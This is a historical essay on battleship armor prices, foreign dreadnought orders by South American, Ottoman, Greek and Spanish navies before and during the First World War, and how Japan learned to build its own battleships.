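By 1913 the three firms' bids were often "identical to a cent", as the new secretary of the navy, Josephus Daniels, complained in his annual report. He also charged that in 1911 American firms had sold armor to Italy at £79 a ton while charging their own navy £84, according to *To Break the Armour Ring* (1914), a summary in New Zealand's Evening Post. By his account, they were supplying the Japanese battlecruiser Haruna at a little over £81, when similar armor for an American battleship cost £88 to more than £100. *Armor Bids Identical; Explanation is Sought!* (1913) had already reported the bids in the Salt Lake Herald-Republican that August.

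Both American Heritage and Bethlehem Steel blame the bidding on the Navy's habit of dividing every order among the firms. A firm that gets a share whatever it bids has no reason to bid low, which explains high bids better than identical ones. Sealed bids could agree to the cent only if the firms had talked to each other or followed the same reference, such as the last contract price. In February 1916 a Senate committee found "every evidence of combination and collusion instead of competition, but no proof".

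Daniels wanted the government to make its own armor. He estimated that a plant with a capacity of 10,000 tons a year could produce it for $262.79 a ton, while the makers charged $425. Bethlehem replied in open letters to Congress and advertisements in 3,257 newspapers. It did not dispute his figure, which matched its own shop cost at full output, but the figure left out administration, insurance, taxes, depreciation and interest, and assumed that the plant would always be busy. Bethlehem's plant had run at about a third of capacity on average, and a naval board estimated that this raised the cost by 30 percent.

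Bethlehem put its full cost at $399 a ton when running at two-thirds of capacity, or 8,000 tons a year. If the idle third added 10 percent to the shop cost, overhead was about $111 a ton, or roughly $0.9 million a year on a plant worth $7.1 million. That is not outrageous, though it counts interest on Bethlehem's own capital as a cost. Bethlehem nevertheless offered to sell at $395, and then at any price the Federal Trade Commission chose. It admitted that almost any price above shop cost was better than scrapping the plant. Bethlehem made these offers only after the Senate had voted for a government plant, which suggests that the threat of building one was worth more than the government plant would be.

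Congress authorized the plant anyway, on August 29, 1916 (West Virginia Division of Culture and History, *Naval Ordnance Plant in South Charleston*). The armor appropriation was $11 million. More than 100 places offered sites on the first day of hearings, but none of the private makers offered to sell its works (*Tender Many Sites for Federal Plant*, a newspaper report). South Charleston, West Virginia, won the plant after the Charleston Chamber of Commerce donated 205 acres (Clio, *South Charleston Industrial Park (Formerly Naval Ordnance Plant)*).

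The builders started with a shell factory and did not break ground for the armor works until October 1918, according to the West Virginia Division of Culture and History. The works poured its first steel on February 2, 1921, almost four and a half years after the act. The Navy stopped construction on February 9, 1922, three days after the Washington Naval Treaty was signed. According to American Heritage, the plant ran millions over budget, its armor cost nearly twice the private price, and it closed after a single batch. A plant that shut down before it was finished was bound to have high costs per ton, so its costs are a weak test of Daniels's estimate.

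The plant did reopen, contrary to American Heritage's account. The Navy kept it on standby until June 1939, when Carnegie-Illinois Steel agreed to run it for the government at cost plus a fixed fee, according to Camp (2002), in *Birch rod to arsenal*. Camp also writes that while the plant was idle, the government used it as a "birch rod", a threat to make private firms accept fair labor standards. The plant made armor plate during the Second World War (West Virginia Explorer (2025)).

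### Krupp and Dillingen

The German Reichstag had a similar quarrel in 1900 while considering a large naval building program. *German Armor Plate Manufacture* (Guenther, 1900), a letter from the American consul general in Frankfurt, summarizes the committee debate. Newspapers had put the armor profits of Krupp and Dillingen at 176 million marks. Baron von Stumm, who controlled Dillingen, replied that the new ships needed 49,000 tons of armor, costing 113 million marks in total. Even if half of that were profit, he wrote, the two firms together would make only 3.5 million marks a year over sixteen years.

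Stumm's critics answered that the true cost, including refitting older ships, was 260 million marks, half of which would be about 8 million a year. They unfairly treated the 50 percent as an admission, when Stumm had offered it as an absurdly high assumption. His figures give a price of about 2,300 marks, or $549, a ton, almost exactly what the US Navy had paid for the armor of Kearsarge and Kentucky.

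The German navy's representatives told the committee that they meant to break the monopoly by attracting competitors, and that steady orders under the new program would help. They thought a state armor works would be an enormous undertaking. No third maker appeared. If the American yearbook is right, the price had fallen about 11 percent by 1914, to about $490, though the two figures compared may cover different mixes of plate. This fits Weir's view that the navy made some progress on price. Unlike the US Navy, Tirpitz could not turn to a supplier like Midvale or threaten to build his own plant. Krupp and Dillingen kept their advantage over him on speed of delivery, which mattered most to him.

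### Price and access

Armor was a modest part of a battleship's cost, so even large changes in its price did not make a fleet unaffordable. Corker gives two export prices from around 1910, when John Brown was selling jointly with Vickers and Armstrong. Spain agreed to pay £120 a ton, which gave Brown a 42 percent margin. Turkey paid about £86 a ton because the group bid low to beat fierce competition. Brown's third of the Turkish ship's armor weighed 1,437 tons, so the whole ship needed roughly 4,300. At that weight, the price difference comes to about £147,000, or between 7 and 8 percent of the cost of Iron Duke.

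Russia's purchases were larger. In the summer of 1900 it ordered 2,000 tons of Krupp armor from Bethlehem and 2,300 tons from Carnegie for its new battleships, according to a news item printed beside Guenther's letter. Carnegie's order was worth about $1.5 million, or about $650 a ton, well above the $545 that the US Navy thought too much. French and German makers had competed for Bethlehem's contract. Although no Russian maker belonged to the group and Russia's state armor works could not meet its needs, the country could still choose among suppliers in three countries.

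The American dispute of 1899 is the best evidence that high armor prices could hold up a naval program. Nine months after Congress had authorized three battleships and three armored cruisers, the Navy could not order even their hulls, because nobody would sell armor at $300 a ton. But the makers were willing to sell at a higher price, so Congress could end the delay by paying more, as Russia did.

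## What happened to countries that bought their battleships abroad?

Before 1914 a navy without its own armor works, gun shops or large slipways could get a dreadnought if someone would lend it the money. Brazil, Argentina, Chile, the Ottoman Empire and Greece all ordered battleships from foreign yards, and Spain built three at home with British help. Sellers competed hard for these orders and rarely refused one. When the war began, British and German yards were still building dreadnoughts for these customers, and they delivered none of them during the war.

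### Brazil orders first

Brazil's navy had decayed after the revolts of the 1890s. In July 1906 its government, which was profiting from a boom in coffee and rubber, ordered three 13,000-ton battleships with 10-inch guns from Armstrong. HMS Dreadnought made the design obsolete within months. Brazil had the first pieces scrapped and spent the money on dreadnoughts of about 19,000 tons, each with twelve 12-inch guns and costing roughly $8.9 million. In April 1907 Armstrong laid down Minas Geraes and Vickers began São Paulo. *The 'Loose Dreadnoughts'* (Erhart, 2019) points out that Brazil was the third country to have dreadnoughts under construction, ahead of Germany, France and Russia. Much of Erhart's account of the diplomacy follows the historian Seward Livermore.

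Many foreign journalists could not believe that Brazil wanted the battleships for itself, and guessed that it was buying them for Britain, Japan or another power. In 1908, members of the House of Commons discussed buying the ships so that no rival could.

Argentina had more reason to worry. It exported about 80 percent of its grain and beef, mostly through the River Plate, which a few warships could blockade. Its leaders first looked for ways to avoid an arms race. The businessman Ernesto Tornquist proposed that Brazil sell one ship to Argentina and one to Chile, but Brazil's foreign minister rejected the idea at once. In 1908 the Argentine foreign minister, Estanislao Zeballos, proposed demanding one of the dreadnoughts and invading Brazil if it refused. The plan leaked, and he had to resign. That December the Argentine Congress voted $55 million for the navy.

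| Ship | Buyer | Builder | Keel laid | Main guns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minas Geraes | Brazil | Armstrong | Apr 1907 | 12 × 12-inch | Joined Brazil's navy, 1910 |
| São Paulo | Brazil | Vickers | Apr 1907 | 12 × 12-inch | Joined Brazil's navy, 1910 |
| Rivadavia | Argentina | Fore River | May 1910 | 12 × 12-inch | Joined Argentina's navy, Aug 1914 |
| Moreno | Argentina | New York Shipbuilding | Jul 1910 | 12 × 12-inch | Joined Argentina's navy, Feb 1915 |
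| Rio de Janeiro | Brazil | Armstrong | Sep 1911 | 14 × 12-inch | Brazil sold it to the Ottomans, Dec 1913; Britain seized it, Aug 1914 |
| Almirante Latorre | Chile | Armstrong | Nov 1911 | 10 × 14-inch | Britain bought it, Sep 1914, and sold it back, 1920 |
| Almirante Cochrane | Chile | Armstrong | early 1913 | 10 × 14-inch (planned) | Britain bought it and made it an aircraft carrier |
| Riachuelo | Brazil | Armstrong | never | 8 × 15-inch (planned) | Canceled, May 1915 |

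### Argentina's three rounds of bidding

Argentina's naval commission in London asked for bids in early 1909 and kept its requirements vague, so that builders would offer their newest ideas. Thirty-eight firms from Britain, the United States, Germany, France and Italy sent 134 tenders, 67 of them for the two dreadnoughts. The commission twice picked the features it liked best, wrote them into a new specification and sent it to all the bidders.

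This infuriated the builders. John Biles, a British professor of naval architecture, complained in The Times only after a British firm had lost. He said Argentina was spreading British design practice around the world, and put the combined cost of preparing the bids at £80,000 to £100,000.

Governments backed their own builders. The German government allegedly offered its yards a 15 percent bonus to help them underbid competitors. The British minister in Buenos Aires reminded the Argentines of an earlier promise to order the two largest ships from English yards. The United States had done little for its arms exporters under Theodore Roosevelt, but President William Howard Taft, who took office in 1909, made winning such contracts part of his foreign policy. He sent a friend, the lawyer Charles Sherrill, to Buenos Aires to win the order.

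In the last round, the commission asked six firms how fast they could build a 27,500-ton ship for no more than £2.2 million. Fore River, the Massachusetts yard, promised one in 24 months. Armstrong wanted more money and at least nine more months. British representatives then pressed the commission to let Armstrong cut its price by $570,000, which would have put its bid below Fore River's. The State Department responded by offering inducements, including money for a Pan-American conference in Buenos Aires and a promise to discourage Brazil and Uruguay from disputing Argentina's rights in the River Plate. On January 21, 1910, the commission chose Fore River by seven votes to six. Fore River passed one of the two ships to New York Shipbuilding under a prior agreement, and Argentina spread its destroyer orders among Britain, France and Germany as consolation.

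Price mattered as well as diplomacy. Erhart gives the American tender as £78.3 a ton, against £85.9 for the Italian, £86.3 for the British, £87.4 for the French and £88.2 for the German. On a 27,500-ton ship, the gap between the American and British prices would be £220,000, or about $1.07 million. A cut of $570,000 would not have closed it, so the figures may come from different rounds or from ships of different sizes. The secretary of the Argentine commission attributed the low American price to cheap steel. Bethlehem, which was to supply the armor and guns, also had spare capacity, so it had good reason to accept a low price abroad, as it had in Russia in the 1890s.

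The winning bid was cheap partly because it was unrealistic. By March 1913, when Rivadavia was already about ten months late, Bethlehem had delivered only six of the ship's twelve heavy guns. Turbine failures then delayed the ship further. Argentina commissioned it 55 months after awarding the contract, whereas Armstrong had asked for at least 33 months.

The US Navy also gave up some secrets to win the contract, agreeing to install its own fire-control system, the equipment for aiming a ship's guns together, which navies guarded closely. When Senator Robert La Follette demanded an explanation in 1911, the secretary of the navy replied that American firms needed the same official help that European gunmakers got.

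### Chile

Chile's order was less of a contest. Its navy had had close ties to Britain's since the 1830s and had bought eight ships from Armstrong during an earlier arms race with Argentina. When it asked for tenders in 1910, it specified British-made guns. The American minister protested and got the deadline extended, but his naval attaché did not believe Chile could order anywhere but England.

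The competitors still tried to win orders. Germany sent Von der Tann, then the fastest capital ship in service, on a sales tour of South America. The United States sent its new battleship Delaware to Valparaíso and told the captain to show the Chileans everything except the fire control. Britain responded by sending a cruiser squadron. The United States was also willing to provide a $25 million loan if Chile ordered a battleship in America.

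Chile ordered the battleship Almirante Latorre from Armstrong in November 1911 and a second ship the following July. Armstrong had bid about $1 million a ship less than the American firms, and the Rothschild bank provided the financing. The American bids may have been less competitive than those in Argentina because Chile's demand for British guns would have deprived Bethlehem of some of its most valuable work. As a consolation, Bethlehem received $2 million of orders for coastal artillery.

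### Why no seller stopped the race

In 1906 Roosevelt's government urged Brazil to halt its naval program, warning of an arms race. The Baron of Rio Branco, Brazil's foreign minister, answered that giving in would reduce Brazil to a puppet of the United States, like Cuba. Washington had nothing to withhold, because Brazil had ordered the ships in England. In 1909 the United States was itself selling dreadnoughts to Argentina.

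Britain had the means and some reason to stop the race at the start. British investors and traders had a lot at stake in South America, and Britain's minister in Buenos Aires, W. H. D. Haggard, wrote in 1906 that he was constantly hearing how much Britain would lose by any setback to Argentina. Yet he and his successor also lobbied for the resulting naval orders. Much of the Admiralty favored exports because they let British industry expand at almost no cost to the government. This mattered because the supply of heavy guns and mountings determined how fast warships could be built.

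A British refusal would have annoyed Brazil and probably only delayed it, because no government that refused an order could expect its competitors to refuse it too. Argentina's tender drew bidders from five countries, and any of the American or German yards would have welcomed Brazil's order as well.

Britain had, however, helped to end the earlier race between Argentina and Chile by mediating agreements that the two countries signed in May 1902. Neither would acquire more warships for five years without giving the other 18 months' notice, and both gave up ships already on order. Britain bought Chile's two battleships, and Japan bought Argentina's two armored cruisers. The export market made the agreements cheaper to carry out, because other navies were willing to buy the unwanted ships. But Brazil was not a party to the agreements, and by 1906 both Argentina and Chile wanted to get out of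 them so that they could respond to Brazil's program.

### The Ottoman dreadnoughts

The Ottoman Empire ordered its first dreadnought, Reşadiye, from Vickers in the summer of 1911. The ship had ten 13.5-inch guns and cost £1.8 million, or £2.9 million including interest (Conlin 2021, *'Our Dear Reşadiye'*). Investors were wary of the Treasury bills that were to pay for it. Vickers agreed to accept up to £320,000 of the price in these bills, in effect lending the Ottomans part of the money to buy the ship. Frank Barker of Vickers justified this by the prospect of further business in Turkey, the Balkans and Greece.

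The Ottomans' purchase of a second ship shows how difficult it was to keep a dreadnought from a determined buyer. In 1913 Brazil put the unfinished Rio de Janeiro up for sale because it was short of money and newer designs had already outclassed the ship. The Russian government encouraged Greece, the Ottomans' main naval rival, to buy it, and the French Foreign Ministry also opposed a sale to the Ottomans. The Ottomans bought it in December and renamed it Osman. They had the money because the private French bank Périer Frères issued 100 million francs (about £4 million) of Treasury bills for them without telling the ministry. An Ottoman minister later claimed that the interest was 20 percent.

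By then the Ottomans were widely expected to use their new ships to recover the Aegean islands that Greece had captured in 1912, but British firms kept selling to them. In April 1914 Vickers and Armstrong signed a contract worth almost £4 million for another battleship and several smaller vessels. That month the navy minister, Cemal, demanded stronger assurances that Britain could not seize the ships he was ordering.

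On July 31, 1914, Winston Churchill sent British sailors aboard Reşadiye before an Ottoman crew could raise their flag, which would have made taking the ship diplomatically harder. The Admiralty took Osman on August 3. Reşadiye was incomplete, and Vickers had planned to deliver it around mid-October, but Ottoman newspapers reported that it had been half an hour from sailing. The Foreign Office asked the Ottomans to transfer the contract for Osman and offered to repay what they had spent.

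Conlin shows from bank and Vickers archives that the Ottomans financed both ships with loans, and had paid only 36 percent of Reşadiye's total cost when they lost it. But many Ottomans believed that ordinary people had paid for the ships through the Navy League, a patriotic fundraising society, and historians long repeated this. When a bank suggested selling Reşadiye in July 1913, the former finance minister, Cavid, replied that no cabinet could do it, because of the League. A year later, the same belief made the seizure look like theft from the public.

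The Ottoman government signed a secret alliance with Germany on August 2, only two days after Churchill acted. That timing makes it doubtful that the seizure was the main cause, though it is often described that way. The seizure did help the Ottomans who wanted to join the war. Germany then gave the Ottomans the light cruiser Breslau and the battlecruiser Goeben, one of the two ships whose early contracts had alarmed the Admiralty in 1909. So even in wartime the Ottomans found another supplier within weeks, but that supplier was an ally that wanted them to fight, and by November they were at war with Britain.

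### Chile's ships and Brazil's

Britain treated Chile more gently. It formally bought Almirante Latorre on September 9, 1914, and renamed the ship Canada. Chile was a friendly neutral and supplied nitrates that Britain needed for explosives, which gave it some leverage. In 1917 Chile received five submarines as part compensation for the ships it had lost, and in 1920 Britain sold Almirante Latorre back, but Chile had gone without a dreadnought for the whole war. The second ship, Almirante Cochrane, became the aircraft carrier HMS Eagle. *The Windfall Battleships* (Muddysley, 2023) reviews a history of the four large ships that Britain gained from foreign orders, two Chilean and two Ottoman.

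Britain also stopped work for Brazil. Armstrong had planned to lay down Riachuelo, a 30,500-ton ship with 15-inch guns, in September 1914. Once the war began, British yards needed the steel, slipways and workers for the Royal Navy, and the order lapsed the next year. Argentina had not yet taken over either of its dreadnoughts when the war began, though Rivadavia had passed its trials and needed only minor work. Both were built in the United States, which was neutral and delivered them.

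Brazil's first two dreadnoughts had been delivered, so no seller could withhold them, but Brazil still depended on foreign suppliers for upkeep and before long lacked the spare parts and skilled repairers to maintain them. When it entered the war in 1917, both ships needed modern fire control before they could serve with the British fleet. São Paulo left for a refit in New York in June 1918. Fourteen of its eighteen boilers failed the next day, and the voyage took 42 days. The refit was supposed to last six months, but the ship stayed in New York until January 1920.

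### Salamis and Jaime I

Greece split its order for the 19,500-ton battleship Salamis between Germany and the United States. In 1912 it chose the Vulcan yard in Hamburg to build the hull and Bethlehem to make the armor and eight 14-inch guns. Vulcan laid the keel in July 1913 and launched the hull in November 1914. By then the British blockade had closed the route from America to Hamburg, and the armor and guns never arrived. Bethlehem sold the guns to Britain, which mounted them in four monitors (slow, shallow-draft ships for bombarding coasts). The unfinished hull stayed in Germany until shipbreakers scrapped it in 1932.

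Buying from two suppliers can protect a customer when either could do the whole job. Greece needed both suppliers to deliver, and a safe sea route between them, so splitting the order made it more vulnerable. Even if the guns had reached Hamburg, Greece might not have received Salamis, because the German navy would have been tempted to keep the ship, much as Britain had kept Reşadiye.

Greece also tried to get battleships quickly by buying ones that other countries no longer wanted. After losing the battleship Rio de Janeiro to the Ottomans, it bought two old American battleships, Mississippi and Idaho, in the summer of 1914. The head of the British naval mission to Greece thought them "entirely useless for war", according to Conlin. The United States delivered them, but they were no substitute for a dreadnought.

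Spain owned the shipyard that built its dreadnoughts but still depended on Britain for materials and technical help. A Spanish company with British partners ran the yard, at Ferrol, and built three small ships of 15,700 tons there. The First World War delayed the last two.

| Ship | Keel laid | Launched | Completed | Launch to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonso XIII | Feb 1910 | May 1913 | Aug 1915 | 2 years 3 months |
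| Jaime I | Feb 1912 | Sep 1914 | Dec 1921 | 7 years 3 months |

Shortages delayed both ships, but Jaime I was at a much earlier stage when the war began. Its eight 12-inch guns were respectable in 1912 but badly outclassed by 1921. Spain had authorized three larger battleships in 1913 but never began them. Spain was neutral and had no quarrel with Britain, but Britain had more urgent uses for its own industry.

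### Was any of this deliberate denial?

Britain's seizure of the Ottoman ships comes closest to a deliberate denial aimed at the buyer. The British government may well have wanted to keep two dreadnoughts away from a possible ally of Germany. But it also took ships ordered by Norway, four destroyers ordered by Greece, and Chile's battleship, and none of those countries was a likely enemy. Britain was short of time and wanted every large warship it could get. The blockade that stopped Salamis was also deliberate denial, but it was aimed at Germany.

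The clearest attempt to control where dreadnoughts went was aimed at keeping Argentina's two ships from other buyers. The American contract gave the United States the right of first refusal if Argentina sold them, mainly to protect the navy's secrets. When rumors of a sale spread in early 1914, the US Navy did not want the ships, because newer designs were already overtaking them, but it did not want another country to have them either. After war broke out, Britain and Germany each insisted that the United States keep the ships from the other. French bankers acting for Russia offered twice the contract price, intending to pass the ships to Greece. Argentina had already decided to keep them. Its parliament had defeated three bills to sell them by June, so the United States never had to use its right of first refusal to stop a sale that Argentina wanted.

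One later case looks more like a supplier successfully restraining a buyer. In 1924 the American naval mission in Brazil recommended a ten-year program that included two battleships of 35,000 tons each. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes feared another South American arms race and wrote that he would rather recall the mission than be responsible for the plan. Brazil dropped it. American pressure probably helped, but Brazil had little interest in battleships by then. In 1921 it had turned down Britain's offer to sell it the former Rio de Janeiro, a ship Brazil had ordered ten years earlier.

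## How did Japan learn to build its own battleships?

Japan started from much the same position as Brazil and Chile. British yards built all six battleships and 16 of the 24 destroyers that Japan had in its 1904–05 war with Russia, according to *The Newcastle shipyards in world history* (Batson, 2018). But with nearly every large order, Japan sent people to the seller's works to learn how to make the next ship or gun at home. By the end of 1920, it had built a battleship with bigger guns than any other in service.

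### Learning from the sellers

Chida (2019), in *Purpose of the Establishment of the Kure Naval Arsenal*, describes Japan's learning as a repeating cycle. The navy drew up an expansion plan, ordered weapons abroad, and sent engineers to the maker while it enlarged one of its own arsenals. When the engineers came home, they taught local workmen, who practiced by repairing and altering the imported weapons. The arsenal then made weapons of the same type and passed the skills on to other yards and to private firms. Chida relies on the records of one arsenal up to about 1905, so this is a good account of how Japan learned but doesn't establish a general rule.

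The navy had tried the method on small craft first. In 1886 it ordered 17 torpedo boats from the French firm Schneider. Schneider was to build ten in France for assembly near Kobe, and to send materials and engineers to Japan for the other seven.

Krupp had armed most Japanese warships since the 1870s, but it lost the navy's business to Armstrong after refusing to let a Japanese officer see its works. The officer, Lieutenant Yamanouchi Masuji, was inspecting gunmakers in 1888–89, when the navy was choosing quick-firing guns for its new cruisers. At Armstrong, a director named Noble took him straight to the workshop, had a gun taken apart and put back together, and explained the shells and charges. The navy chose Armstrong's gun in June 1889. Chida attributes the change of supplier to this welcome, although the story comes from Yamanouchi's memoirs and the quality of the gun presumably mattered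 too. By 1897 Japan was making guns of the same kind at Kure.

The Japanese parliament, the Diet, approved money for the first two modern battleships in February 1893, after the emperor intervened. In July the navy told Yamanouchi to study the steel for 12-inch gun barrels. A naval student named Mera had been working on cruisers at Armstrong's shipyard since 1891 and was due to go home in October 1894. When he heard that Armstrong would build one of the battleships, Yashima, he asked to stay. The naval attaché in London supported him, pointing out that no Japanese student had yet worked on a battleship, and Mera got three more years.

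In 1895 the navy also sent ten workmen and two assistant engineers to Armstrong and other gunmakers for two years, and later sent more. Yamanouchi thought this worked far better than hiring foreign instructors. He was probably right, since experience was also the hardest part of armor-making to copy. Another of the men, Hasebe Kosaburo, spent two years at Armstrong from 1894. In March 1900 he went to Vickers, which was building the battleship Mikasa, to learn how to make battleship steel, including armor.

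### Kure

Naval leaders picked Kure, a harbor on the Inland Sea near Hiroshima, as early as 1881 because it was easy to defend. They wanted to build the navy's main shipyard there, and later its main gun factory. For years the government gave them only a fraction of the money they asked for, until Japan defeated China in 1895 and received a large indemnity. Of that money, 30 million yen went into a fund for replacing warships.

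The Diet approved a plant for guns of up to 12 inches, with construction to run from 1900 to 1904, but the upper house rejected a plan for an armor works in early 1901. So the navy invited members of both houses to Kure that November and showed them a 6-inch trial plate that it had tested with gunfire. The upper house passed the armor plan on February 8, 1902.

These plants were cheap compared with the ships they served. The navy asked for 6.29 million yen for the armor works. At about 50 cents to the yen, that is $3.1 million, almost exactly what an American armor plant had cost in the 1890s. The gun plant and its machinery added roughly 3.3 million yen. Together the two plants would have cost about $4.8 million, a little over half what Brazil paid for one dreadnought a few years later. These are budget figures rather than final costs, and they leave out the shipyard and the years of training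 abroad.

Kure also needed a slipway long enough for a battleship, and the base seems to have obtained it by fraud. In 1894 it reported finishing its third slipway, 190 meters long, for 28,706 yen. Chida doubts this, because Kure built no known ship there, the specification has no date, and "rebuilding" the slipway later cost four times as much. He concludes that the base built a tiny dummy and spent the rest of the money on workshops. An employee who joined in 1895 remembered three slipways, but said the third was the smallest. In 1903–04 the base used the budget for a fourth slipway to build the real third one, 225 meters long.

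In 1905 Kure laid down Tsukuba, a 13,750-ton armored cruiser with battleship guns and armor from Kure's own works. The largest ship Chida records at Kure before then was a 3,120-ton cruiser. The naval yard at Yokosuka laid down Satsuma, the first battleship built in Japan, also in 1905. Armstrong and Vickers delivered Japan's last two British-built battleships in 1906.

### Japan Steel Works

Kure alone could not make enough heavy guns for a large fleet. In 1907 Armstrong, Vickers and a coal company from Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, founded Japan Steel Works at Muroran, mainly to make gun barrels for the navy (Asia Sentinel's *One Steel Mill Holds Key to the Nuclear Revival* (2008)). The two British firms together held half of the capital.

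A March 1909 cable from London, printed in the Otago Witness as *Guns for Japan* (1909), reported that the works was almost complete and that British experts would help run it. The cable also said that the Japanese government meant to buy the works, but Armstrong and Vickers were still shareholders during the First World War. Japan had also just ordered many gun mountings from Armstrong, according to the cable.

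The new works soon produced heavy guns. According to NavWeaps, it made all the guns of a 12-inch type that Armstrong and Vickers had designed jointly. These guns entered service in 1912 on Japan's first two dreadnoughts, Kawachi and Settsu. Because money was short, each ship had only four of them, and its other eight 12-inch guns were of an older, shorter type.

### The Kongo class

By then Japan could build large ships, but it built them slowly and to outdated designs. The battleship Aki was laid down in 1906 and not finished until 1911, according to Payne's *Japanese Battle-cruiser Kongo* (1978). In 1909 the navy planned four battlecruisers of about 19,000 tons with guns of different sizes. That November Britain laid down Lion, which was much larger and better armed, and the Japanese abandoned their design.

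The Japanese navy went back to Vickers in late 1910 and ordered one ship, Kongo, of 27,500 tons. The British naval architect George Thurston designed it, and Japan would build three more to the same design. The contract required Vickers to pass on as much of its technology as possible. More than 100 Japanese specialists spent 18 months each at Vickers while Kongo was under construction. Counting inspectors and people who came for the trials, about 200 Japanese went to Britain for the ship. In 1895, the navy had sent only ten workmen and two assistants.

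The table gives the likely origin of the main parts of each ship. The makers of some parts for the last three are uncertain.

| Ship | Hull | Armor | 14-inch guns | Turbines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kongo | Vickers, Barrow | Vickers | Vickers | Parsons design, from Britain |
| Hiei | Yokosuka (state) | Krupp type, probably from Kure | Vickers design; maker uncertain | Parsons design, probably from Britain |
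| Kirishima | Mitsubishi, Nagasaki | Krupp type, probably from Kure | Vickers design, probably made in Japan | Parsons design; maker uncertain |
| Haruna | Kawasaki, Kobe | Krupp type, at least partly from the United States | Vickers design, probably made in Japan | Brown-Curtis design; maker uncertain |

Accounts differ on how much of Hiei came from Britain. Navy General Board writes that most of the ship's equipment came from Britain and was assembled in Japan, while The National Interest's *Japan's Powerful Kongo-Class Battleships Had British 'DNA'* mentions only "some" British parts. The first account is more believable, because Yokosuka began Hiei ten months after Vickers began Kongo, when few of the Japanese specialists could have finished their training.

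Japan's purchase of American armor for Haruna, at the low price that had annoyed Josephus Daniels, is more surprising because Kure had been making armor plate for years. Kure probably could not make enough for three battlecruisers and the battleship Fuso, which were all under construction in Japan at the same time.

The state yards also had no free slipways for Kirishima and Haruna, so the navy ordered the ships from Mitsubishi and Kawasaki, which had never built a capital ship. This was the last step of Chida's cycle, in which the state arsenals passed their skills on to private firms.

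Vickers took 31 months to build Kongo, from laying the keel to completion. Yokosuka took 33 months to build Hiei, and the two private yards took 37 months each. Japan had therefore caught up with German yards, which took 36 to 40 months, though its yards were working from a finished British design and with some British parts.

Payne reports that the Admiralty came to regard Kongo as better than Lion and altered its own next battlecruiser, Tiger, as a result. The Admiralty never admitted borrowing anything from Kongo. If Payne is right, Vickers had sold Japan a better ship than the Royal Navy had at the time.

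### From 14-inch to 16-inch guns

The original plan for Kongo called for ten 12-inch guns. In November 1910 Vickers offered the Japanese a 14-inch gun, which it labeled a 12-inch in its own documents to hide the true size, according to NavWeaps. The Japanese navy did not adopt the gun until November 1911, after trials. By then the ship had been on the slipway for ten months, and it had room for only eight of the larger guns.

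Vickers made the guns for Kongo and supplied some finished guns and forgings for a few years afterwards. Kure and Japan Steel Works made most of the rest. The total was about 100 guns. The four Kongos and the four Fuso and Ise class battleships that followed carried 80, which leaves about 20 as spares. A barrel lasted 250 to 280 rounds.

Kure laid down the battleship Nagato in August 1917 and completed it in November 1920. It carried eight 16-inch guns of Japanese design and was the first battleship in any navy to have guns of that size. After the Second World War, American naval investigators reported that Japan had copied its 14- and 16-inch turrets from the British-built ones in Kongo, with some improvements, such as better protection against flash. By 1920, seven years after Vickers delivered Kongo, Japan could build turrets without Vickers but still based them on the firm's designs.

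### How long did independence take?

How long Japan took to learn depends on whether one counts to the first Japanese-made example or to the last purchase abroad. The estimates below start from the first known case of a Japanese engineer or student learning the relevant work for a modern battleship.

| Item | Learning begins | First Japanese-made example in service | Last known foreign supply | Years to first example | Years to last foreign supply |
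|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulls | 1894 | 1907 (Tsukuba) | 1913 (Kongo) | 13 | 19 |
| Heavy guns | 1893 | 1912 at the latest (Kawachi class) | mid-1910s (Vickers guns and forgings) | up to 19 | just over 20 |
| Armor | 1900 | 1907 (Tsukuba) | about 1913 (Haruna) | 7 | about 13 |

The figure for guns may be too high, because Kure had a plant for 12-inch guns several years before 1912. The figure for armor may be too low, because Hasebe and others had already learned something about steelmaking in the 1890s. Armor still seems to have been the quickest of the three to master. Japan started on it late, when Vickers had a proven process to teach and Kure already had experience with gun steel.

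Each of these periods was far longer than a naval crisis. If Britain had stopped supplying Japan in 1895, Japan's navy would have had to find another supplier or go without new battleships for a decade or more. By 1915 the same decision would only have been an inconvenience.

Indirect evidence suggests that the navy still imported materials, tools and shells in 1921. Ikeda (1984), in *On the Munitions Industry in Japan 1906-1913*, found that as Japan stopped buying foreign warships, it bought more foreign materials, machines and other arms. Its total payments abroad for munitions therefore did not fall.

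The First World War made this dependence obvious. *The Ships-for-Steel Vessel "Eastern Soldier" and Its Surviving Drawings*, by Ishizu, Yamagami and Hashimoto, describes Japanese shipyards as flooded with orders but short of steel. Japan got more steel from the United States in exchange for merchant ships. Toolmaking was also vulnerable. JACAR's *Uraga Dock Co., Ltd*, an entry in a Japanese archive catalogue, lists a shipyard's high-speed steel and drills among goods under a British wartime export embargo.

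Japan's industry had grown by 1921, but the country probably still imported much of its steel and iron, many of its best machine tools, and nearly all the nickel in its armor. It was also still learning about armor-piercing shells. According to NavWeaps, the navy acquired German shells after World War I and bought British ones from Hadfield in 1924, then used what it learned to design its own. Japan still depended on foreign materials long after it had stopped needing foreign shipyards, so the United States could withhold them in 1940 and 1941.

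### Why did Britain allow it?

Profit is the simplest explanation for why British firms helped Japan. *The Business of Armaments*, a history of Armstrong and Vickers, describes how Armstrong cultivated Japanese officials and hosted their delegations, and Vickers later won lucrative contracts in the region. In 1914 it emerged that Vickers's Japanese agents had bribed an admiral in connection with the order for Kongo.

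Armstrong and Vickers had reason to train a customer to do without them. Krupp had lost the navy's gun orders after it refused to show its works, so secrecy could also lose a firm business. Shares in Japan Steel Works also let Armstrong and Vickers earn money from guns that Japan would otherwise have made without them.

The British shareholders in Japan Steel Works did not gain lasting control of it. Nagura found in his *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* that the company boomed during the war while these shareholders, busy with orders at home, drew back from both technical help and senior management.

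The British government had its own reasons to help Japan after the two countries signed an alliance in January 1902. A stronger Japanese navy seemed useful to Britain as long as they were allies. Yamamoto (2007), in *From Newcastle, Bound for Japan*, writes that the alliance greatly reduced what Britain had to spend on naval defense and brought work to its shipyards. Britain brought its battleships home from China in 1905, as it grew more worried about Germany. According to Payne, the alliance also allowed the Admiralty to give Japan considerable technical help with Kongo.

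The transfer began before the 1902 alliance, however. By then, Armstrong had been training Japanese engineers for over ten years, and British yards had delivered all six battleships that Japan would use against Russia. The British government had let private firms sell what they liked.

It is harder to document that the British government feared other countries would sell to Japan than that British firms did, but the fear would have been reasonable. In the early 1890s a French gunmaker and a French shipyard trained the engineer who later ran gun production at Kure. American firms were willing to supply armor for Haruna. If Britain had refused to sell, it might have delayed Japan by some years, but it would also have sent Japan's orders, and the influence that came with them, to France, Germany or the United States.

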